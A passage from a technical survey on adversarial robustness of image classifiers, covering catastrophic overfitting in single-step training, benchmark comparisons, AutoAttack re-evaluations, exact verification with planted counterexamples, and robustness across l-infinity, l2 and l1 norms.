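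Even a multi-step test can miss the collapse if it is too weak. The collapsed network had 86% accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255. This attack was weak partly because its steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255, less than the budget, but mainly because the gradients near the original image had become misleading, a problem called gradient masking.

The averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44% to 46% under ten-step PGD throughout. Pan first had to recompute their batch-normalisation statistics, because otherwise they performed no better than chance. The stable accuracy is partly due to delay, since 100 updates replace only about 5% of the average. But delay does not explain all of it. In the logs of 11 earlier CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the average also collapsed in four, 6 to 24 epochs later, and never collapsed in the other seven.

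To find out why training does not repair the damage, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level all the way. On the paths that ended in collapsed weights, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so gradient descent does not push them back. Likewise, in the one-pixel example, deepening the dip at δ = 0.4 does not change the loss at δ = 1.

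### Resetting to the average

If the average stays robust while the current weights fail, a trainer can go back to it. Pan's rule works as follows:

1. After each epoch, measure accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images.
2. If it is more than 8 points below the best value so far, replace the weights with their running average.
3. Wait at least three epochs between resets, and stop after five.

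The threshold of 8 points comes from past runs. Healthy runs never dropped by more than 6.5 points, and collapsing runs always dropped by at least 9.6 points in their first bad epoch.

Pan combined the rule with a single-step method that also penalises differences between the logits for the original and the attacked image. Without the rule, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and ended at about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With it, all four finished between 50.19% and 50.61%. This is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because three of those four runs never collapsed and so never triggered a reset. Pan notes that even adding measurements to a run can change whether it collapses.

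The direct evidence comes from the fourth run, which recovered and reached 50.61% with the threshold at 8. With the threshold at 10, the detector missed the first bad epoch, and the run reset one epoch later to an average that had already deteriorated and ended at 7.94%. Resetting at a fixed epoch, without a detector, gave 49.99%, so the reset itself appears to save the run, provided it comes early enough. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

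The rule does not fix plain FGSM training, which reached only 38.34%. Pan argues that plain FGSM pushes the weights steadily in one direction, so the average eventually moves with them, whereas the extra penalties leave only random drift, which averaging cancels. However, Pan made the batch-by-batch measurements on plain FGSM and not on the method that the resets protect, which leaves a gap in the argument. The rule also missed one failure, in which a run without resets kept 59% accuracy under PGD on the held-out images to the end of training, while its test accuracy under 50-step PGD fell to 25.6%.

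### Is the collapse a kind of backdoor?

Zhao and colleagues (April 2026) compare a collapsed network to one with a backdoor, which behaves normally until the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and then gives an answer the attacker has chosen. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. On this account, the network learns to respond to the perturbation as a trigger for the correct class, using a separate pathway from the one that recognises the object. This would explain why accuracy under FGSM can exceed accuracy on unaltered images.

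Their experiments mostly used a budget of 16/255. They added a penalty that pushes each perturbation away from its class average, which should make triggers harder to learn. This penalty prevented the collapse for two single-step methods on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also found that collapsed networks contain weights whose size is unusually far from their layer's average. Penalising these outliers kept all three runs of each method stable. One epoch of ordinary training on unaltered images, a known treatment for backdoors, could also restore a collapsed network, although they warn that the collapse tends to recur.

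A penalty that prevents the collapse does not by itself show what causes it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also prevented it at 8/255 with two older gradient penalties unrelated to triggers. One of Zhao and colleagues' own measurements also fits their theory poorly. Perturbations for different classes formed distinct groups before the collapse and overlapping groups afterwards, whereas class-specific triggers should keep them apart. They reply that the trigger makes up only a small part of the perturbation.

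The two 2026 accounts also differ on where the damage lies. In a collapsed network, Pan restored the earlier values of the groups of weights that had changed most. This raised accuracy under PGD only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, so the change seems to be spread throughout the network rather than concentrated in a few outliers. However, the two accounts use budgets that differ by a factor of two, and a weight can be an outlier in its layer without having changed much during the collapse.

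Otherwise the accounts are compatible. Zhao and colleagues describe how a collapsed network may produce its answers, and Pan describes why the training loss does not reverse the collapse. Neither account lets us predict which runs will collapse.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Papers on single-step training often use different networks, schedules and data, which makes their results hard to compare. For their April 2026 benchmark, Pan and Yao reimplemented 21 training methods, including two versions of PGD training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method for 100 epochs at 8/255, using no extra data and three random seeds. The table shows a selection.

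| Training method | Unaltered images | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10% | 2,937 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 55.82% | 49.89% | 2,647 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 53.12% | 48.64% | 1,824 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 52.87% | 47.99% | 5,612 |
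| FGSM, random start | 77.66% | 48.27% | 43.09% | 1,902 |
| FGSM | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28% | 1,996 |

NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and attacked images, LIET removes label information from the training attack, and FGSM-PGI starts the attack from gradients saved earlier in training.

The right baseline in the table is the second row, PGD with weight averaging, and no single-step method in the benchmark beats it under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Single-step methods do beat the plain PGD in the first row by more than five points in less than half the time, but that comparison is probably unfair because the first row was almost certainly trained without averaging. Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, yet the table lists PGD both with and without that label, and the two results are six points apart. The first row also has a peak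 memory use of 1.30 gigabytes, compared with 1.39 for both plain FGSM and PGD with averaging, which have to store a second copy of the weights.

The choice of checkpoint also affects the scores. For each run, Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. This is sensible, but a run can collapse and still get a respectable score from an earlier checkpoint. Plain FGSM scored 37.28% in their experiments, whereas its final weights scored almost zero in those of Wong and colleagues and of Andriushchenko and Flammarion. Testing a checkpoint this way also adds roughly a tenth to the forward and backward passes of a single-step epoch.

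Selecting by PGD can also favour a network that resists PGD but few other attacks. The ELLE method averaged 47.19% under 50-step PGD but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce that average and spread. Even among the stable methods, the ranking depends on the attack used for testing. LIET beat PGD with averaging by 1.8 points under 50-step PGD but trailed it by 0.5 points under AutoAttack.

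Good CIFAR-10 results did not always carry over to harder datasets. NuAT, the best single-step method on CIFAR-10, scored only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where PGD with averaging scored 26.90%. LIET did much better, with 26.64% on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes and larger images, LIET scored 19.88% and PGD 19.77%, and LIET took well under half the time.

### What the extra steps buy

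Andriushchenko and Flammarion varied the number of steps in the training attack. The table shows accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, averaged over five CIFAR-10 networks, using the final weights with no early stopping.

| Training attack | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
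| PGD, 2 steps, with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, the second step added 3.3 points and the next eight added only 1.6 more. Each update takes two forward-backward passes with one step, three with two steps, and eleven with ten. Two-step PGD also took less compute than GradAlign and was at least as accurate, but the test used only 1,000 images, so differences of about a point mean little.

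At a budget of 16/255, two steps were not enough. The five runs averaged 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points, which suggests that only some of them collapsed. Each step was 8/255 long, the same length as the single FGSM step that fails at the smaller budget. Ten steps of 3.2/255 were stable and gave the best result in the table. The number of steps a training attack needs therefore depends on the budget, because each step must be short enough that the gradient still approximates how the loss changes along it.

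Newer single-step methods may have closed much of the gap at 16/255. With the outlier penalty, Zhao and colleagues' best network finished training with 32.73% accuracy under 50-step PGD, close to the 33.24% from ten-step training. The training recipes and tests differ, so the comparison is rough, and the FastAT Benchmark does not cover budgets above 8/255.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, training with a multi-step attack improves accuracy under AutoAttack by less than half a point over the best single-step methods and takes about two and a half times as long. The larger benefit is reliability. PGD with averaging was first or close to first on all three datasets and varied little between runs, without the extra penalties that single-step methods need and that sometimes fail on new data. Someone who trains with a single-step attack still needs to test the model on held-out images with a strong multi-step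 attack, because the training loss doesn't show when robustness has collapsed.

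## What does resisting an attack prove?

A single adversarial example proves that the network is not robust at the image it came from, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once on the altered image. A failed attack does not by itself prove robustness, because the attack may have missed an adversarial example within the budget. Linear classifiers are an exception, since the best possible attack on them is known. For neural networks, how strongly a failed attack supports robustness depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if an adversarial example existed.

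### The case for PGD as a universal adversary

Mądry and colleagues argued that a failed PGD attack is strong evidence that a model is robust. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning it does about as well as any attack that relies only on gradients.

The evidence came from the test mentioned earlier, in which PGD started from 100,000 random points per image and the final losses clustered tightly. The test used five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The end points were far apart and the directions to them were nearly at right angles, so the runs had not all reached the same peak. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The ball apparently contained many separate peaks of almost the same height.

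*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports that PGD runs from many random starting points reach similar losses. It conjectures from this that no attack using only input gradients would find a much higher loss. If so, a network that resists PGD resists all such attacks. The paper compares this to cryptography, where a cipher counts as secure if no attacker can break it in a realistic amount of computing time.

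The clustering of the losses was measured on ten images. Extending it to other images, other networks and every other gradient-based attack is an extrapolation that no theorem supports. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated peaks with a much higher loss could still exist. Even 100,000 runs can easily miss one. Suppose PGD reaches such a peak only from starting points where 20 particular pixels all lie in the upper half of their allowed range. About one random start in a million meets that condition, so 100,000 runs would miss the peak about 91% of the time.

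For l-infinity attacks on their own networks, the conjecture has held up fairly well. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 network in 2020, robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. On the MNIST network it fell from 89.62% to 88.50%, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, accounted for nearly all of that drop. Both versions of Auto-PGD left the MNIST network at 90.57%.

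### When gradients mislead the attack

The same MNIST network was also an early case in which PGD overestimated robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained it against l-infinity perturbations of 0.3, then attacked it in l2. PGD could not find adversarial examples even at a budget of 4.5, enough to turn 20 black pixels completely white. Perturbations that large can change which digit a person sees, so the network could hardly be as robust as it seemed. An attack that uses only the network's predictions, not its gradients, then showed that the network was much less robust in l2 than PGD had suggested, though still more robust than an ordinary network.

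The likely cause is the thresholding in the network's first layer. Suppose a filter outputs max(x − 0.4, 0) for a pixel of brightness x. A black pixel has to brighten by more than 0.4 before the output changes, so its gradient is zero. In an l-infinity attack with a budget of 0.3, that zero is accurate, because no allowed change to the pixel affects the output. In an l2 attack, it is misleading, because the budget allows the attack to turn the pixel white, which would change the output. PGD misses this change because a zero gradient gives it no direction in which to move the pixel.

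This is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead to them. Very large logits can also cause it by making the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as can the distorted loss surface left by catastrophic overfitting. A network with a random component masks its gradients because the gradient changes each time it is calculated.

Masking also means that resistance to PGD does not imply resistance to black-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues expected robustness to PGD to give an even stronger guarantee against black-box attackers, because they have less information. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, including ignore the gradient, but PGD relies on the gradient and can therefore fail where a black-box attack succeeds.

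### The AutoAttack re-test

By 2020, researchers had published many defences whose robustness had been measured mainly with PGD. Croce and Hein collected networks from 35 papers at leading conferences and ran AutoAttack on them all with the same settings. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of the 49 deterministic networks, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and by more than 30 points for eight. It also fell by more than 10 points in seven of nine tests on randomised networks.

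The one network whose score did not fall came within 0.03 points of the published figure. Its developers had tested it with a variant of PGD that used 180 restarts of 200 steps, so a thorough evaluation was possible without AutoAttack, but it took much more computation.

The table compares the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with three networks whose scores collapsed: two CIFAR-10 networks, one by Zhang and Xu and one by Pang and colleagues, and an MNIST network by Taghanaki and colleagues. FAB is AutoAttack's minimum-norm component.

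| Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Taghanaki and colleagues | 64.25% | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

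The network in the third row had no robustness, but a test using only the cross-entropy attack would have ranked it as the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the world. All four attacks in AutoAttack have failures like this, but some are worse than others. Across all the networks without a random component, the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind the best attack. The largest gaps for the other three were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy.

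Adversarial training did well in the re-test. On CIFAR-10, the most robust networks were trained with variations of it, and several newer defences with claims of record robustness did worse than the 2017 method. On MNIST, however, the most robust network came from certified training. Croce and Hein also found that some researchers had tried to follow the evaluation guidelines that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 and still overestimated the robustness of their defences.

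### Adaptive attacks

AutoAttack applies the same procedure to every network. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, based on how that defence might interfere with standard attacks.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A small change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. An adaptive attacker computes the gradient as if the rounding step were absent, then tries the resulting image on the complete system. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, cite two studies that broke a series of published defences by tailoring the attack. Carlini and Wagner wrote a new loss function for each defence, and Athalye and colleagues found ways around masked gradients.

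Croce and Hein had to adapt AutoAttack for networks with a random component. They averaged 20 gradients before each Auto-PGD step and accepted a Square Attack change only if it helped the attack on average over 20 forward passes. They considered FAB unsuitable for these networks because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make the network classify them correctly again. For one family of networks, they attacked the version in which randomness mattered least and reused the resulting adversarial images against the others. This lowered one network's robust accuracy from a reported 47.6% to 9.92%.

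Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. A network that resists it may still be fooled by an attack designed specifically for that network.

### Signs that an attack has failed

Some patterns in the results suggest that a network has survived because the attack was broken:

- **An attack with less information does better.** Mądry and colleagues' wide FGSM-trained network was 95.1% accurate when FGSM used the network's own gradients. On FGSM images computed for a different, ordinarily trained network, its accuracy was only 53.7%. Their PGD-trained network showed the expected order, with 56.1% under its own FGSM images and at least 67.0% under those from any other network.
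- **A gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one.** Square Attack and similar methods usually find fewer adversarial examples than Auto-PGD, so when they find more, the gradients are probably misleading.
- **Most of the gradient is exactly zero.** The attack then leaves most pixels where they started.
- **Accuracy stays high at an absurd budget.** A ten-class classifier should fall to about 10% once the l-infinity budget exceeds 0.5 and the attacker can turn every image grey. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. Its authors had tested only with FGSM.

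In August 2026, Durgule examined whether the course of an attack also indicates how robust a network is, using three copies of a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST. Durgule measured robust accuracy using 20-step PGD with three restarts.

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
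| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For each network, Durgule then took 3,000 correctly classified images and recorded the loss at every step of a single PGD run at ε = 0.1. The average curves of the two adversarially trained networks were very similar, ending at losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, since the two networks differ by 60 points at ε = 0.2. But the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the networks are only about two points apart, so one would expect similar curves.

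The gradient measurements are more informative. Durgule calculated the cosine between successive gradients at the start of the attack, which is close to 1 when PGD moves in a steady direction. It averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, although the two were almost equally accurate under attack at that budget. A network can therefore resist PGD without a steady gradient. The low value might also mean that PGD missed adversarial examples for the second network, in which case its measured accuracy of 68.24% is too high. Durgule ran no gradient-free attack that could rule this out.

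The number of attack steps before an image was misclassified separated the networks most clearly. This result is partly circular, because the share of images not misclassified within 20 steps is itself a measure of accuracy under attack.

### Comparing attacks with exact answers

Measuring how many adversarial examples an attack misses requires knowing which inputs have one. A complete verifier can determine this because, given enough time, it returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists.

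The difficulty is that "enough" time can be very long. 3-SAT is a standard hard problem in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause might be "A or B or not C". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that encode such puzzles as small ReLU networks. Each input represents one variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true.

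One unit can check the clause above, because max(C − A − B, 0) equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. One output of the network can add up the failures, while a second detects any input strictly between 0 and 1. An input with no failures and no in-between values solves the puzzle. A program that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known method can do. The largest puzzles in the set have 100 variables, which gives about 10³⁰ possible assignments.

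Real networks are often easier than this worst case. Tjeng and colleagues expressed the search for an adversarial example as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU unit receives an input x that is known to lie between l and u. If u is at most 0, the unit always outputs 0, and if l is at least 0, it always outputs x. Otherwise the program introduces a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and requires the output y to satisfy

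y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = x, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0, so the constraints reproduce the unit exactly.

Every undecided unit can double the number of cases, so the solver first tries to prove that as many units as possible never switch within the ε-ball. On one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, this step removed the need for branching on a typical image, and the solver averaged 3.5 seconds per image. When Tjeng and colleagues calculated the limits l and u over all valid images instead of the ε-ball, the average rose to 58 seconds.

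"Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming" was the first paper to determine the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier against l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1. Its solver found adversarial examples for 4.38% of test images and proved that the other 95.62% had none. Across the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in the study, the solver also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack did, so accuracy under the attack overstated their robustness.

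*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) shows one such miss on an image of a handwritten eight, again with a budget of 0.1. The network still classified the image as an eight under the worst perturbation that PGD found, but an exact solver found a perturbation that made the network classify it as a two. In a two-dimensional slice through the ball, the misclassified region occupied only a corner, and the gradients did not reliably point towards it.

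Exact verification remains slow, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen used certified training to produce six convolutional networks and checked 10,000 test images on each with α,β-CROWN. This verifier bounds the network's output over a region and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bound is too loose. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 were unresolved after 1,000 seconds. The share was 14.33% for the worst network, a wide one trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Kaulen then selected 60 of the checks for the competition, favouring slow ones, and α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, resolved 38. Networks from ordinary adversarial training are much harder to verify, so nobody can currently use an exact verifier to measure how far AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of the best ones.

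### Networks with hidden counterexamples

An adversarial example is easy to check, but a proof of robustness is only as reliable as the program that produced it. If one verifier reports a proof and no other tool can find an adversarial example, the report is hard to confirm or refute. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for an entire set of vision-transformer problems, and the organisers later found the results unsound.

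Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, got around this by training networks with adversarial examples at known locations. They generated random inputs with random labels and chose a perturbation for each of ten inputs per network, with every coordinate within 2% of the budget. Such a point lies near a corner of the l-infinity ball. The training loss had two parts:

- A margin term made the network give a chosen wrong answer at the planted point. The term stopped pushing once the wrong class was ahead by 0.01, because a larger lead made the point easier for attacks to find.
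- Adversarial training made the network answer correctly everywhere that PGD looked. It trained on the perturbations from the last 300 epochs together, since fixing only the newest ones tended to undo earlier fixes.

Zhou and colleagues then searched for the planted errors with AutoAttack and with 1,000 PGD runs of 5,000 steps each, or up to five million PGD steps per image. For 206 of the 260 points planted in 26 networks, neither attack found any adversarial example in the same ball. In two networks, they measured the distance from the planted point to the nearest input that the network classified correctly. It averaged 0.00026 at a budget of 0.5 and 0.00073 at a budget of 0.2, so the errors sit in extremely small pockets. A ball with 25 coordinates, one of the sizes they used, has about 34 million corners where such a pocket could lie.

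The networks also exposed faults in some verifiers. α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, reported proofs for images that had planted adversarial examples. Both relied on a software library that wrongly assumed the windows in an average-pooling layer never overlap. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou also reported false proofs for vision transformers and one other network. Its developers suspect a fault in how it works with an outside solver.

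These experiments prove that a network can resist a very thorough attack and still have an adversarial example, but they do not measure how often that happens in networks nobody has tampered with. The networks are tiny, with between 10 and 75 inputs compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, and the pockets took deliberate effort to create. When Zhou and colleagues kept the margin term but trained only on each epoch's newest perturbations, as ordinary adversarial training does, none of the planted points stayed hidden. This makes it less likely that ordinary training often produces such pockets by accident, though the experiment counted only planted points and would not have detected others. Larger networks have far more room for such pockets, and exact verifiers cannot yet search networks of that size.

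## Does robustness in one norm carry over to another?

Even an exact verifier proves robustness only for the ball it has searched. An attacker bounded in another norm can choose from a different set of perturbations. Whether a network that withstands l-infinity attacks also withstands l2 attacks depends partly on how much the two sets overlap.

### How the two balls overlap

For any perturbation δ with d coordinates,

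‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

An l-infinity ball of radius ε contains the l2 ball of radius ε and fits inside the l2 ball of radius ε√d, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, so the standard l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 contains the l2 ball of radius 0.031 and fits inside the l2 ball of radius 1.74. The usual l2 radius of 0.5 lies between these two values, so neither standard ball contains the other.

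A network that is robust to every perturbation in a set is also robust to those in any subset, but not necessarily to perturbations outside the set. Robustness in l-infinity at 8/255 guarantees l2 robustness only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual budget of 0.5. Robustness in l2 at 0.5 guarantees l-infinity robustness only up to about 2.3/255. The gap widens with image size. An ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so robustness at the usual l2 budget of 2 guarantees l-infinity robustness only up to about 1.3/255.

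The two budgets also allow different kinds of change. An l2 budget of 0.5 can change only 254 of the 3,072 values by 8/255 each, but it can also change a single value by 0.5, which is 16 times the l-infinity limit. For a linear classifier whose weights all have the same size, the l-infinity attack lowers the margin about 3.5 times as much as the l2 attack, but if only one weight is nonzero, the l2 attack lowers it 16 times as much as the l-infinity attack.

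### Measured transfer

In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against one norm at a time and tested each network in l-infinity, l2 and l1. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Its usual budget of 12 is enough to switch 12 colour values from 0 to 1, so l1 suits attacks that change a few values a lot.

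| Trained against | Unaltered images | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| l2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| l1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |

The last column is union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under all three attacks.

Under l2 attacks, the l-infinity network is only nine points behind the network trained for l2, even though the l2 budget is 16 times the radius that containment guarantees. The reverse transfer is weaker, with the l2 network 21 points behind the l-infinity network under l-infinity attacks. Training evidently produces some robustness beyond what the geometry guarantees, but very little of it transfers from l-infinity to l1.

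How much robustness carries over to another norm also depends on the architecture. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained several networks against l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. Their ResNet-18 had 78.60% accuracy on unaltered images, 58.20% under l2 attacks and 8.05% under l1 attacks. A vision transformer trained with the same optimiser was less accurate on unaltered images (64.65%) and under l2 attacks (50.42%), but more accurate under l1 attacks (32.59%). On ImageNet, Croce and Hein tested two published networks trained against l-infinity attacks. Under l2 attacks with a budget of 2, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 62.9% on unaltered images to 17.7%, and a transformer's fell from 66.4% to 40.1%. Neither network exceeded 3.1% under l1 attacks.

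On MNIST, robustness transfers poorly between l2 and l-infinity in both directions. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, a network trained against l2 attacks had 99.2% accuracy on unaltered digits, 69.2% under l2 attacks with a budget of 2, and 0.4% under l-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.3. The network trained against l-infinity attacks had 99.1% accuracy on unaltered digits, 13.6% under the l2 attacks, and 90.3% under the l-infinity attacks. The l-infinity budget is unusually large here, since it allows perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 8.4. The 13.6% figure also depends on including gradient-free attacks, because l-infinity training on MNIST can mask the gradients that l2 attacks use.

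A network's leaderboard score in one norm is a poor guide to its robustness in others. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that, for ten RobustBench networks, accuracy in the worst norm averaged 23.5 points below accuracy in l-infinity.

### Training against several norms at once

To be robust in several norms, a network has to train on perturbations from the union of their balls. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to do this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). Both run a separate attack for each norm. The "max" strategy trains on whichever perturbation has the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. With three norms, either strategy takes about three times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

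Averaging the losses can hide a failure. Suppose a two-class network has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.6 on an image under the three attacks. It misclassifies the image under the third attack, but its average loss of 0.6 is lower than that of a network that has a loss of 0.65 under every attack and classifies the image correctly each time.

Multi steepest descent (MSD), from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, chooses among norms at each iteration of a single PGD run. It computes one gradient, tries the best step for each norm, projects each result onto that norm's ball and keeps the one with the highest loss. The extra work is mostly forward passes, so training takes about twice as long as with one norm. The best l1 step changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient, which makes progress very slow, so in practice the attack changes several of the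 coordinates with the largest gradients at once.

Some methods save compute by running only one attack per batch. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) picks the norm at random. Croce and Hein's method, E-AT, picks only between l1 and l-infinity, and favours the norm in which the network currently makes more errors.

E-AT can leave out l2 because of a fact about linear classifiers. For weights w, the dual-norm formula given earlier requires a margin above ε₁ · max|wᵢ| at an l1 budget of ε₁, and above ε∞ · ‖w‖₁ at an l-infinity budget of ε∞. Since ‖w‖₂² is at most max|wᵢ| · ‖w‖₁, multiplying the two conditions gives

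margin > √(ε₁ε∞) · ‖w‖₂.

The classifier is therefore robust in l2 up to √(12 × 8/255) ≈ 0.61, above the usual budget of 0.5. Without linearity, robustness is guaranteed only up to 0.22, the radius of an l2 ball contained in the union of the two balls. Neural networks are not linear, but Croce and Hein varied the two training budgets while holding their product fixed and found similar l2 robustness each time, as the linear formula predicts.

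They also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with each method. The times below come from shorter runs on the same architecture, where l-infinity training alone took 151 seconds per epoch.

| Training method | Seconds per epoch | Unaltered images | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of three attacks | 466 | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| Average of three attacks | 479 | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
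| MSD | 306 | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| SAT | 161 | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| E-AT | 160 | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

Training on the worst of three attacks gave a union accuracy of 44.0%, compared with 6.3% for l-infinity training, and lowered accuracy under l-infinity attacks by only 2.4 points. E-AT came within two points of that union accuracy in about a third of the training time.

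MSD does not beat the simpler worst-of-three method here, although the paper that introduced MSD reported 47.0% for MSD and 34.9% for worst-of-three on CIFAR-10, at a slightly smaller l-infinity budget. That paper probably understates how well worst-of-three can perform. It described the method as hard to tune, and its network trained against l1 alone scored only 7.9% under l1 attacks, compared with 59.5% for Croce and Hein's, which suggests that the l1 attack used in training was weak.

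### Fine-tuning and recent results

A network that is already robust in one norm needs little further training to become robust in others. Croce and Hein started with a WideResNet-70-16, a large CIFAR-10 network trained on extra data. Its accuracy was 90.7% on unaltered images, 65.6% under l-infinity attacks and 8.1% under l1 attacks. Three epochs of E-AT raised its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2% but lowered its accuracy under l-infinity attacks by 11.3 points, a much larger drop than the ResNet-18's.

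Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, tried to limit that loss. Their method adds a penalty to the training loss on the worse of the l-infinity and l1 attacks. The penalty measures how far the network's predictions on the two attacked versions of an image diverge, and it applies only to images that the network still classifies correctly under the l-infinity attack. Fine-tuning the same WideResNet gave 90.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 53.3% union accuracy, compared with 89.6% and 51.6% for their own run of E-AT. An ImageNet transformer reached 66.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 29.1% union accuracy.

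Three papers from 2026 report union accuracies, but none of them exceeds 53.3% on CIFAR-10 at the standard budgets:

- Yan and colleagues compared optimisers, using networks trained from scratch. Their highest union accuracy was 40.64%, with 78.75% on unaltered images.
- Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, added a penalty on correlations between weights to RAMP. With the l-infinity budget cut to 2/255, union accuracy rose from 59.1% to 59.9%. With the l2 budget raised to 1.5 instead, it rose from 37.1% to 37.5%. Jiang and Singh had already reached 60.1% at the first set of budgets by fine-tuning.
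- Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, reached 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, both more than two points above the best method they compared with.

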